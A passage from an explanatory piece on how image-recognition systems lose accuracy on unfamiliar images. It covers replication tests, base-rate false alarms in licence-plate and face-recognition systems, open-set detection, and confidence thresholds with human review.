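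The sampling term alone can push the ceiling on the error rate above 100%, which makes the ceiling useless. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory with simple classifiers of product reviews, for which $d$ was 1,601, and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind of product. With 5,500 reviews and $\delta = 0.05$, the term is about 9.3, or 930%. Lowering it to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million unlabelled reviews of each kind. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that they had far too little data for a meaningful number. Modern networks are much more flexible than these classifiers, which makes the term even larger.

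If $\mathcal{H}$ includes a network that can tell NIH's chest X-rays from Mount Sinai's almost perfectly, the difference term is at least 0.999. The formula then allows an error of practically 100%, although the AUROC of the diagnostic network trained at NIH fell only from 75.0% to 69.5% at Mount Sinai. The term counts all visible differences between the sources, including ones that don't affect the diagnosis.

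Later researchers have proposed many other ceilings of this kind. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 and found that none of the original papers had computed a complete value. They tested four on handwritten digits and X-rays, and every ceiling was above 100%, and so uninformative. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to choose a better starting point for the calculation. But the test was favourable, because the covariate shift was genuine and every new image was of a kind the old source could have produced. They add that nobody can verify covariate shift statistically. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) offers a method that comes close to a guarantee, but still describes trustworthy, informative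 ceilings as an open problem.

### Three tests of the fall

Without a useful ceiling, researchers have to collect new images and measure the fall. Three well-known tests differ greatly in how much they changed.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new images collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. The researchers kept the same classes, took photographs from the same website and a similar upload period, followed the original instructions, and hired workers through the same online marketplace to check the labels. The accuracy of the best classifier they tested still fell from 82.9% on the original images to 72.2% on the new ones. With a test set of this size, chance could explain only about one percentage point of the drop.

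The most recent classifiers lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. They should have lost the most if, as some suspected, developers had tuned their software to the old test set over many years. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of the new photographs, scores returned almost exactly to their original level, which suggested that their workers had let in slightly harder pictures.

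Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, largely confirmed this. Both collections used workers' votes to decide which photographs clearly showed their class. Each photograph had only a few votes, so the measure was noisy, and matching the collections on it made the new one harder. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. ImageNetV2 is now better evidence that scores are sensitive to the choice of pictures than that models generally fail on new ones.

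*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) made much larger changes. It had people photograph household objects in their own homes, with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ObjectNet shares 113 object classes with ImageNet, and these account for 18,574 of ObjectNet's images, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). Models performed 40% to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on other test sets.

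Since the background, rotation and viewpoint all changed together, the drop doesn't show which of them mattered. Borji, in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), objected that the classifiers were built to name one object but were tested on cluttered scenes with several. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that much of the drop disappeared when Borji gave the classifiers each object on its own.

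*Objaverse* (2022) isolated the effect of rotation by rendering 3D models of objects from 12 random angles on a plain background. Classifiers scored far lower on a single random view than when recognising any of the 12 views counted as a success. This comparison exaggerates the effect of rotation, because 12 attempts would give a higher score than one even if the errors had nothing to do with the angle.

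ObjectNet's original figures describe the software of 2019, and by 2022 Zhai and colleagues had reported 82.5% accuracy on ObjectNet for a large pretrained model. Unusual views of ordinary objects still cause errors. Lin and colleagues put about 40,000 yes-or-no questions to ten recent models that can answer questions about pictures, and all did worse when common objects appeared in odd forms or in out-of-the-way places in the scene. They chose those objects partly because other recognition software gave them low scores, so accuracy would probably fall less on ordinary photographs.

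PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs, produced the most extreme result of the three. Its photographers laid single leaves on a plain grey or black background. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé's *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection* (2016) trained software to sort the photographs into 38 combinations of crop and disease. The software was right on 99.35% of the images held back from training. On a small set of photographs from other reliable sources, taken under different conditions, it was right about 31% of the time, compared with 2.6% for guessing. Only the list of classes stayed the same, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the background and how much from the camera, the light or the stage of the disease.

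Even the plain background contained clues to the diagnosis. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, trained a classifier on just eight background pixels from each photograph. It named the crop and disease correctly 49% of the time without any pixels from the leaf. The photographers had presumably photographed each disease in a separate session, with different light and background paper. Software has improved since 2016, so the 31% doesn't predict how accurate a current plant app would be. But a near-perfect PlantVillage score is weak evidence about performance in a field, because newer software can learn the same background clues.

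### Accuracy on familiar and new images

A classifier that does better on familiar images usually does better on new ones too. Recht and colleagues found that ImageNetV2 hardly changed the order of the classifiers, and that a straight line described the relation well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A classifier with 70% accuracy on the original images has an expected accuracy of 57.5% on the new ones, and for a classifier with 80%, the expected accuracy is 68.6%. Every classifier loses accuracy, but a ten-point gain on the original images brings a gain of about eleven points on the new ones.

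In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested whether this holds more widely by comparing many models' accuracy on familiar and new images, including satellite pictures and camera-trap photos of animals. The results again lay close to a line once the researchers stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small difference in accuracy means more. The pattern held for different types of network, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

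A buyer choosing between two systems can therefore often tell which will do better at a new site from their scores on familiar images. Predicting how well either will do is harder, because the line relating scores on familiar images to scores at a site varies between sites. To find it, somebody has to label images from the new site and test several systems on them.

Miller and colleagues also found that the relation was weaker for some artificial distortions of small images and for microscope slides of tissue from different hospitals. They proposed an explanation using a simple mathematical model, in which the relation can break down when the new images differ in how their features vary together. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney and colleagues, 2023) showed that the relation can also reverse, so that models that score better on familiar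 images score worse on new ones.

Zech and colleagues trained five pneumonia networks on different mixtures of patients. The network that scored highest at the two training hospitals scored lowest in Indiana, and the order of the other four also reversed. These networks differed in their training images, while Miller and colleagues mostly compared models trained for the same task on the same source. A buyer comparing products from different companies may be closer to the situation Zech and colleagues studied, since each company has its own training images and perhaps its own shortcuts.

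In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded from earlier comparisons that no special training method had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training when the images change.

### Eye scans in Thai clinics

In all these studies, the software had to give an answer for every image. Many deployed systems can instead reject an image, which protects their accuracy but leaves someone else to deal with the patient. Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, examined photographs of the back of the eye and rejected those it could not grade reliably.

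Earlier tests of such software had mostly used stored photographs. In a study by Ting and colleagues, cited by Zech and colleagues, AUROC for eye disease ranged from 88.9% to 98.3% across outside collections. Those figures don't measure how well the software works when a nurse is trying to take a usable photograph during a busy clinic.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) visited 11 clinics in Thailand and interviewed the nurses who used the system. During its first six months there, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%.

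Poor lighting was a major reason for the refusals. A good photograph of the retina requires a dark room so that the pupil widens, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. At the others, the photographs often came out dim or blurred. Some nurses found the refusals frustrating because they could read the rejected images themselves.

Nurses usually retook images the software rejected, though patients would tolerate only a limited number of flashes. If the software still rejected the image, the study's rules required the nurse to refer the patient to an eye specialist, even when the nurse saw nothing wrong. For some patients, this meant a long journey and time off work, so a few nurses discouraged people from taking part. Google's researchers later changed the rules so that specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before deciding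 whether to refer the patient.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) measured diagnostic accuracy, which the clinic visits did not, in a trial that analysed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The software found 91.4% of cases that threatened the patient's sight, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who reviewed the images. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease.

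That trial began while Beede and colleagues were still visiting clinics, so its results don't show that Google had solved the problem of refused images. The software can be accurate on the photographs it accepts and still refuse many taken in poor lighting, which sends those patients to hospital. To know how the system will affect patients, a clinic needs both the software's accuracy and the share of images it refuses.

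A larger study from India also found high accuracy in routine use. Brant and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, examined a sample from more than 600,000 people whom Google's system had screened at 45 sites. The system detected about 97% of the severe cases and correctly cleared about 96% of the other patients. Google employees took part in both accuracy studies, so neither is fully independent.

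## Why rare targets and unfamiliar objects produce false alarms

In India, Google's eye-screening software found about 97% of severe cases and cleared 96% of other patients. These rates alone don't show how many of the patients it flagged were severely ill, because that also depends on how common severe disease is. If 2% of 10,000 patients have severe disease, the software flags 194 of those 200 people, but also 4% of the other 9,800, which is 392 people. Two thirds of its alerts are then false, although it judges 96% of all patients correctly. If 20% of the patients were severely ill, 86% of its alerts would be correct.

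The software makes mistakes at the same rate in both clinics, but it produces more false alarms in the first because far more people there don't have the disease. The problem is extreme for police cameras used to find stolen cars or wanted people, because almost no one who passes is of interest to the police.

### Precision and prevalence

Let $p$ be the prevalence, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, which is the share of images without a target that still raise an alert. Among $N$ images, $pN$ contain a target, and the system finds $rpN$ of them. The other $(1-p)N$ images produce $f(1-p)N$ false alarms. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and $N$ cancels out:

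$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

When targets are rare, $1-p$ is almost 1, so the outcome depends on how $f$ compares with $rp$. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.01% is twice a prevalence of 0.005%.

Number-plate readers show how such a rate can arise. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software turns each plate into text and compares it with a "hot list" of plates the police are looking for. In a hypothetical city, the cameras make 1,000,000 reads, one per car, and 50 of the cars are wanted. The software misreads 2% of plates, and 0.5% of the misread plates happen to match a plate on the list.

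The software reads 49 of the 50 wanted plates correctly, which gives 49 true alerts. It also misreads about 20,000 of the other plates, and 0.5% of those misreads match the list, which gives about 100 false alarms. Precision is 49 out of 149, or 33%. Two out of three alerts are false, even though a driver who isn't wanted has only a one in 10,000 chance of setting one off.

The next table keeps the software the same and changes only the number of wanted cars.

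| Wanted cars per million | True alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 50 | 49 | 100 | 33% |
| 500 | 490 | 100 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,900 | 100 | 98% |

To reach 90% precision with 50 wanted cars per million, the software could misread only about 0.11% of plates, roughly one eighteenth of the original rate. The police could also reduce the share of misread plates that match the list, for example by raising an alert only if the car's make and colour match as well. Doubling the number of listed plates, by contrast, roughly doubles the chance that a misread plate matches one of them, and it adds true alerts only if the added plates belong to cars that drive past.

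### From characters to plates

The 2% in that example is the share of whole plates misread, but suppliers sometimes quote accuracy per character. Flock Safety, an American company that supplies plate readers to police forces, claims that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly under optimal conditions, according to the California news site Davis Vanguard. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all seven characters of a plate right is

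$$0.96^7 \approx 0.75$$

so the software would misread one plate in four. With that error rate, the invented city would have about 1,240 false alarms and 38 true alerts, and precision would fall to 3%. Misreading only 2% of whole plates would take about 99.7% accuracy per character.

But errors in neighbouring characters tend to occur together. Sims, in *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong*, names blurred images, trees and plate frames among the causes of misreadings, and any of these can spoil several characters at once. This leaves more plates with no errors than if the same number of errors occurred independently.

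An accuracy of 96% per character still limits the share of seven-character plates read correctly to between 72% and 96%. If no plate has more than one error, the average of 0.28 errors per plate means that 28% of plates have an error and 72% are right. If every error falls on a plate whose seven characters are all wrong, 96% of plates are right. Independent errors would give 75%, near the bottom of this range, so real software with the same accuracy per character probably reads more than three quarters of plates correctly. Some plates are also easier to misread because they contain characters that look alike, such as 8 and B.

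Other published figures don't make clear whether accuracy is measured per character or per plate. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* notes that Flock has at various times claimed accuracy of anywhere from 93% to 99%. If 93% is the accuracy per character and errors are independent, only 60% of seven-character plates would be read correctly, which is much worse than reading 93% of whole plates correctly.

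### Roseville's alerts

Police in Roseville, a city in northern California, report that of 1,427 Flock camera alerts from 2023 and 2024 about stolen cars or cars linked to felonies, 1,011 were misreads and 416 were correct matches. Business Insider, which also examined the department's records, made the count widely known.

Misreads are therefore 71% of the alerts, not 71% of all the plates the cameras read. Only reads that match a hot list raise an alert, so the count leaves out nearly all misreads, as well as correct reads of plates on cars that nobody is looking for.

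The 71% figure doesn't show how accurately the software reads plates. Suppose again that 0.5% of misread plates match the list. If the software misreads 2% of plates, 71% of alerts would be false when about 42 cars in every million are wanted. If it misreads 20%, the share would be the same when about 510 in every million are wanted. Telling these cases apart would require the total number of reads and a check of a random sample of them.

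Flock blamed the installation, which it called a "particularly unique deployment". Roseville had the cameras photograph only the backs of vehicles to avoid recording drivers' faces. Flock added that the city used older hardware and that the cameras were higher and further from the traffic than it usually recommends. Distance is a plausible cause, because characters on a distant plate cover fewer pixels. It is less obvious why the back of a car should be harder to read than the front, and Jalopnik doubted that part of the explanation. Jalopnik also pointed out that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment, and asked why the company hadn't replaced the older cameras.

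If Flock is right about the causes, its advertised accuracy applies only to certain camera positions and equipment. Counting alerts in a city with a standard installation would show how much the position matters, provided the city had a similar share of wanted cars and a similar hot list.

Flock also says the Roseville cameras have improved a great deal since 2024. The police have not confirmed this, because their data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. In April 2025, according to Davis Vanguard, a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong, and that some of the characters the cameras had mixed up did not look much alike. One week is a small sample, and the supervisor may have written because that week was unusually bad.

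Officers also recorded cases in which the cameras missed wanted cars, including cars linked to mailbox burglaries and a deli break-in. The count of alerts doesn't include these misses.

The police say that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest, because their rules require staff to compare the plate with the alert before anyone acts on it. That check reduces the harm from false alarms but doesn't change the software's precision.

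### Repeat alerts, partial plates and outdated lists

The software misread one Roseville man's license plate at least six times, taking a 9 for an 8. The false alerts continued after he removed a plate cover that officials thought might be to blame. Counting each alert separately gives six or more errors, although all of them came from the same misread digit on one car.

Correct alerts also repeat, and they may do so more or less often than false ones. Suppose a stolen car passes eight cameras and sets off an alert at each, while two innocent drivers each set off one false alarm. Precision is 80% if the police count alerts, but 33% if they count vehicles. The first figure matters to a dispatcher who has to answer every alert, while the second is closer to what a resident would want to know, which is how likely a flagged car is to be stolen.

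In 2025, Oakland's 290 Flock cameras made 638,747,333 reads and raised 1,099,837 alerts, according to the police report in the city's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026). That is about 3,000 alerts a day, or one for every 581 reads, compared with one for every 6,700 reads in the invented city, where each car was read once.

According to the police report, cameras can read the same plate many times in a day. A car driven around Oakland with a stolen plate can therefore raise dozens of correct alerts in a week. The report doesn't include the number of different plates behind the alerts or the number of misreads, so nobody can calculate precision from it.

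Different agencies also contribute to the total number of alerts. About 657,000 came from official lists, 112,000 from the Oakland police's own lists, and 331,000 from lists made by other agencies that use Oakland's images, though a breakdown by alert type in the same report contradicts some of these numbers. Oakland has switched off notifications for stolen cars and stolen plates because it lacks the staff to respond to them. A low number of arrests per alert would therefore not be evidence that the system misreads plates.

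Repeated alerts are better documented in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined alerts from Axon cameras inside police cars during August and September 2025. About 50,180 alerts came from 5,911 different plates, an average of 8.5 alerts per plate. A major reason was that several police cars would drive to the same incident, and each car's camera read the same plate. Oakland's cameras are mostly on poles, so there is no reason to expect the same average there.

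The review also found 161 alerts in which the software had read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen, so better cameras would not have prevented these false alarms. Delays in updating records can keep a plate on the hot list after the police have recovered the car. The review doesn't report how many of the alerts led to a stop, although Sims writes that the police pulled over 161 innocent people.

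The review can't be used to calculate a misreading rate for Los Angeles. Officers can record how they responded to an alert by choosing from a menu, but if they choose nothing, the software records "no action taken". Several officers may also enter different outcomes for the same incident. After the inspector general's staff removed duplicates, 4,575 of the remaining alerts had either a record that the plate matched and the officer took no action, or the default entry.

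Police forces also accept some false alarms on purpose. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a car whose plate included a small "10". The plate reader left out those digits, so the car matched a listed plate without them. According to the account, the system would have reported a match even if the digits had been full size. Police had asked for alerts on partial matches because a witness may remember only part of a plate.

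A partial plate missing two of its seven characters can match up to 1,296 combinations of letters and digits. Most of those may not be in use, but any car with one of them will raise an alert, even when the software reads every character correctly. The 0.5% in the invented example therefore depends partly on how exact a match the police set the system to require.

### Objects that are on no list

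A plate reader can report that a car is not on the hot list, but a casting classifier with no "none of these" option must label everything as a casting, even a glove on the conveyor belt. *Open-set recognition* is the task of recognising known classes while rejecting everything else.

The usual way of calculating confidence scores makes the problem worse. A network first gives each class $k$ a raw score $z_k$, which can be any number, and then converts the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 1:

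$$c_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier for three types of casting gives a photograph of a bracket raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, which convert to confidence scores of about 94%, 5% and 2%. A photograph of a glove gets raw scores of −4, −7 and −8, because a glove has little in common with any of the castings. Its confidence scores are the same, since the formula uses only the differences between raw scores. The classifier labels the glove a bracket with 94% confidence because it resembles a bracket slightly more than it resembles the other two castings.

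Raising the threshold would not separate these two images, but it would catch many other unfamiliar objects, because their raw scores are often closer together. The simplest way to detect unfamiliar inputs is therefore to reject any image whose highest confidence score is too low.

A second method keeps the information that the formula discards. It calculates $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is high when at least one raw score is high. A threshold of zero would accept the bracket, which gets 4.07, and reject the glove, which gets −3.93. This works only if training has raised the raw scores for familiar objects, and a network can also give high raw scores to objects that were not in its training data.

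Other methods use an earlier stage of the network, which represents each image as a long row of numbers. Software can store these rows for the training images and measure how far a new image's row is from its nearest neighbours. A glove may be far from every casting. But if the network learned to distinguish six castings by outline, it may produce almost the same numbers for a seventh casting with a similar outline, even if its surface is quite different. These methods are therefore most likely to miss the unfamiliar objects that are most likely to appear on a production line, such as new versions of existing parts.

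Builders can also add a "none" class and train the network on pictures of other things, as the makers of the hardware collection did. The network then learns to reject those things and others like them. Nobody can photograph everything that might appear in front of a camera, so a gun detector trained to ignore phones and umbrellas may still raise an alarm over a bag of crisps, as happened at an American school.

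A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also mistake a change in the image for a new object. When camera traps are used in a new region, it may wrongly reject a familiar bobcat because the background is strange, and wrongly accept an unknown cat photographed against familiar rocks. If most rejected images show familiar animals in new surroundings, the operator needs more training images from the new site rather than a longer list of species.

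Factory inspection gives some idea of how well current methods hold up, because the anomaly detectors used there also learn only what is normal and must flag anything else. INP-Former scored almost perfectly on MVTec's older photographs but did far worse on the harder set in the tests published in 2026. Those tests involve small flaws in known products. A whole foreign object should be easier to notice than a hairline scratch, so the result doesn't predict how well a detector would spot a glove on a conveyor belt. It is still a reason to distrust a detector's near-perfect score on a single dataset.

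The rarity of unfamiliar objects also limits these detectors. Testers often report what share of familiar images a detector rejects by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. If that share is 5% and one image in 1,000 shows an unfamiliar object, then out of a million images the detector correctly rejects 950 and wrongly rejects almost 50,000, so fewer than 2% of its rejections are right.

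Someone who installs such a detector also has to choose its threshold without knowing what the unfamiliar objects will be. They can use held-back images of familiar objects to set how many of those the detector wrongly rejects, as Roming and colleagues did with defect-free products. But they can't measure how many unfamiliar objects it will catch, because they have no examples to test.

### Searching a crowd for listed faces

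In live facial recognition, police film people in a public place, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Almost no one who walks past is on the watchlist, so the software has to reject a steady stream of unfamiliar faces. It gives each comparison a similarity score and raises an alert only if the best score passes a threshold.

Each face has as many chances of a false match as there are people on the list. If $q$ is the false match rate for one comparison and the list has $L$ people, the chance of a false alarm for one passer-by is

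$$1-(1-q)^L \approx qL$$

if the comparisons are independent and the result is small. The one-in-a-million false match rate that NIST uses for visa and border photographs would not be nearly strict enough. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it would produce a false alarm for about 1% of passers-by, or roughly 5,000 in a crowd of 500,000.

Police forces report far fewer. Between February and July 2026, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, and the system raised one alert. If the list had 10,000 names, one false alarm in that many faces would mean a false match rate of about one in five billion comparisons. (The size of the list is again an assumption.)

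The single alert was a false match, so the railway trial had a false-alarm rate of about 0.0002% and a precision of zero. If nobody on the watchlist walked past the cameras, no software could have achieved higher precision. If anyone on it did, the system missed them. The trial's figures don't show which of these happened. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a single false alarm is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere between about one in 20 million and one in 90,000.

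The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, uses the technology on a much larger scale. By its own account, it scanned 4.2 million faces in a year and made more than 1,100 arrests as a result, or about one arrest for every 3,800 faces. This ratio doesn't measure precision, because a correct alert may not lead to an arrest, and the number of arrests can't be used to work out how many alerts were false.

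| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | Reported false matches | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Transport Police | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Western Australia Police | over 900,000 | 209 | – | 79 |
| Greater Manchester Police | over 1,000,000 | – | 1 | – |
| Metropolitan Police | 4.2 million | – | – | over 1,100 |

All four rows come from police figures reported by Biometric Update, and a dash marks a number missing from those reports. The Western Australian arrest figure covers the first three months of the trial there.

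The first two forces use the same software, NeoFace M40 from the Japanese company NEC. It raised one alert per half million faces in London and about one per 4,300 in Western Australia. The difference must come from how and where the police used it, for example the threshold they set, the length of the watchlist, and how many people on it passed the cameras.

A police force can partly control prevalence by choosing who is on the list and where the camera goes. At a two-day carnival in Manchester in August 2026, the system raised 34 alerts, leading to 11 arrests. Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* reports that the other alerts concerned registered sex offenders, whose conditions officers checked, and people allegedly known to carry knives. The system also found a missing child. Police said it misidentified nobody. A list that includes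 people the police only want to check on will produce more correct alerts from the same crowd than a list of people wanted for arrest, which raises precision without any change in the software.

Greater Manchester Police also say that the system has misidentified only one person in more than a million scans. But officers look at each alert before they approach anyone, and the force may not have counted false alerts that officers dismissed at that stage. An outside check of every alert, including the dismissed ones, would show how many false alarms the software produced.

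A low average rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. If the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of one in a million for 90% of the crowd and one in 100,000 for the other 10%, a million faces would produce about 1.9 false alarms on average, more than half of them in the smaller group. Testers need many faces from each group to detect such a difference. They also need to use the same threshold that the police use on the street, because a stricter one may make the difference too small to see and a looser one may enlarge it. Greater Manchester's one misidentified person was a white woman, but a single case doesn't show whether the rates differ between groups.

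## How doubtful cases are passed to people

Greater Manchester's officers get so few face alerts that they can look at every one. A power company that receives 10,000 photographs of electricity meters a day can't do the same, because the software would save no work if staff reread every photograph. The company can instead accept the software's readings of the easy photographs and send the doubtful ones to a person. Researchers call this the *reject option*, or *selective classification*.

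The software reads the meter from a photograph and gives its best answer a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the reading goes straight onto the customer's bill. Otherwise, a program puts the photograph in a queue for a member of staff, who reads the meter and enters the figure.

Google's eye-screening software in Thailand worked similarly, but when it rejected an image, the patient could face a long journey to a specialist. The right threshold therefore depends on the burden of a review as well as the harm from a mistake.

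### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out where the threshold should be. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing, and a review cost $d$, measured in the same units. If the software's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of

$$(1-p)\times 1 + p \times 0 = 1-p$$

and sending the case to a person costs $d$. The operator should therefore choose a review whenever

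$$1-p > d$$

which means whenever the chance of error is greater than the relative cost of a review. The threshold for $p$ is $1-d$. If a wrong bill costs £4 to put right and a person's time costs 20p per photograph, then $d$ is 0.05, and staff should read every meter for which the software's confidence is below 0.95. No other rule leaves fewer errors for the same number of reviews, provided the confidence scores are true probabilities.

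The rule also assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 3% of the queued cases wrong, the expected loss from a review rises from 0.05 to 0.08 and the threshold drops to 0.92, so fewer cases are worth reviewing.

Different mistakes often have different costs, and the same reasoning then gives two thresholds. Suppose letting a cracked part through costs £200, scrapping a sound one costs £10, and an inspection costs £1. If the chance of a crack is $q$, the expected cost is £200 × $q$ for passing the part and £10 × $(1-q)$ for scrapping it, so an inspection is cheapest when $q$ is between 0.5% and 90%. A person should therefore look at a part that is 99% likely to be sound, but the software can scrap a part that is 91% likely to be cracked without an inspection.

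If scrapping a sound part cost £1,000 instead, the software could scrap parts on its own only when the chance of a crack was above 99.9%. An authority that issues fines is in roughly this position, because the harm of wrongly accusing someone far outweighs the effort of checking a photograph. It may therefore let the software clear people but require a person to decide every penalty.

### What each threshold costs in staff time

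Two numbers describe a system with a reject option. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without a person, and the selective error rate is the share of those decisions that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases the system decides}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\text{wrong answers among them}}{\text{cases the system decides}}$$

Neither means much without the other. A system can reach a selective error rate close to zero by deciding only the few easiest cases.

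Suppose the power company's software, left to itself, misreads 386 of the day's 10,000 meters. A review takes 30 seconds, and reviewers correct every mistake they see. (The figures are invented.)

| Threshold | Queue | Coverage | Errors left | Selective error | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 386 | 3.9% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 95% | 186 | 2.0% | 4.2 |
| 0.95 | 1,500 | 85% | 66 | 0.8% | 12.5 |
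| 0.99 | 3,000 | 70% | 21 | 0.3% | 25 |

The first four hours remove 200 errors, or about 50 an hour. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 removes about 14 errors for each extra hour, and raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 removes fewer than four. At the strictest setting, staff spend most of the day confirming readings that were already right. This is dull and may affect how carefully they do it.

If each wrong bill costs £4 and each review costs 20p, the day's total cost is £844 at a threshold of 0.80, £564 at 0.95 and £684 at 0.99. The threshold given by Chow's rule, 0.95, is the cheapest of the three. If a wrong bill cost £20, $d$, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, would be 0.01, and the 0.99 threshold would be worth the 25 hours of review it requires.

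An operator can also choose an acceptable error rate first, then find what share of images the software can decide without exceeding it. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used labelled images held back from training to set a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. On ImageNet, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that, for the images the software decided, the true class would be missing from its five best guesses no more than 2% of the time. The software decided almost 60% of the images, which would have left about 40% for people. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the held-back ones.

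With a fixed threshold, the amount of work for staff varies from day to day. On a day when many customers photograph their meters in poor light, the queue at 0.95 might double to 3,000, and the company would need 25 hours of staff time at short notice. It could instead send staff the 1,500 readings with the lowest confidence each day. Staff hours would then stay the same, but on the bad day the software would handle cases that it would normally have passed on, and more errors would get through.

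### Confident mistakes

Poor light sends more images to the review queue, so somebody notices the problem. A change in the images does more damage if the software misreads them with high confidence, because nobody reviews those images.

Suppose the company installs a new type of meter that shows one decimal place. The new meters appear in 400 photographs a day, and in 240 of them the software misses the decimal point, reading 123.4 as 1234, for example. The digits are sharp, so all 400 readings score above 0.99. If these photographs replace 400 that the software used to read correctly, the errors left at the strictest threshold rise from 21 to about 260. Staff still spend 25 hours checking a queue of 3,000 photographs, but none of the new mistakes are in it.

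Raising the confidence threshold further wouldn't catch the wrong readings from the new meters, because they score as high as the correct ones. A detector of unfamiliar inputs might catch the new meters, but only if the network represents them differently enough from the old ones.

Chow's rule requires confidence scores that match real frequencies. A system is *calibrated* if, among all the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, 90% are right. Testers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bands by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps:

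$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in band $b$ and $n$ is the total.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the accurate networks of the time were often badly overconfident. Their simple correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number before converting them to confidence scores. They chose this number using labelled images held back from training. For one network that sorted small pictures into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from about 17 percentage points to about one.

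Temperature scaling can't correct scores for images unlike those used to choose $T$. The casting classifier described earlier labelled both a bracket and a glove "bracket" with 94% confidence. Dividing the raw scores by a $T$ of 2 lowers both figures to 74%. If only 74% of the answers originally scored at 94% were right, the new score is more accurate for brackets, but the classifier still gives a 74% chance that the glove is a bracket.

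*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of producing confidence scores on familiar photographs that were increasingly distorted, for example with blur or noise. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images but gave little protection on strongly distorted ones. Averaging the answers of several separately trained networks held up best overall, though its calibration also declined.

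Newer networks seem to be better in this respect. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that some of the most accurate recent designs were also among the best calibrated, and that their calibration declined less when the images changed. A current system may therefore be less overconfident than those of 2017. But it could still have a specific failure like the decimal point, which affects one kind of image and barely changes average calibration.

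Poor calibration and poor ranking also need different remedies. If every confidence score at a new site is too high by a similar amount, the wrong answers may still have the lowest scores. The operator can then restore the old error rate by labelling some local images and using them to set a higher threshold. If wrong answers score as high as right ones, no threshold can separate them.

### Gaps between groups

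The reject option can also help some groups of images far more than others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that software has learned to tell water birds from land birds partly by the background, and that 1,000 of 10,000 photographs show a bird in an unusual place, such as a duck in a wood. The operator lets the software decide only the photographs on which its confidence is above some threshold.

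| Photographs | Number | Accuracy on all of them | Number decided | Accuracy on those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 9,000 | 95.8% | 8,000 | 99.0% |
| Unusual background | 1,000 | 44.0% | 400 | 35.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 90.6% | 8,400 | 96.0% |

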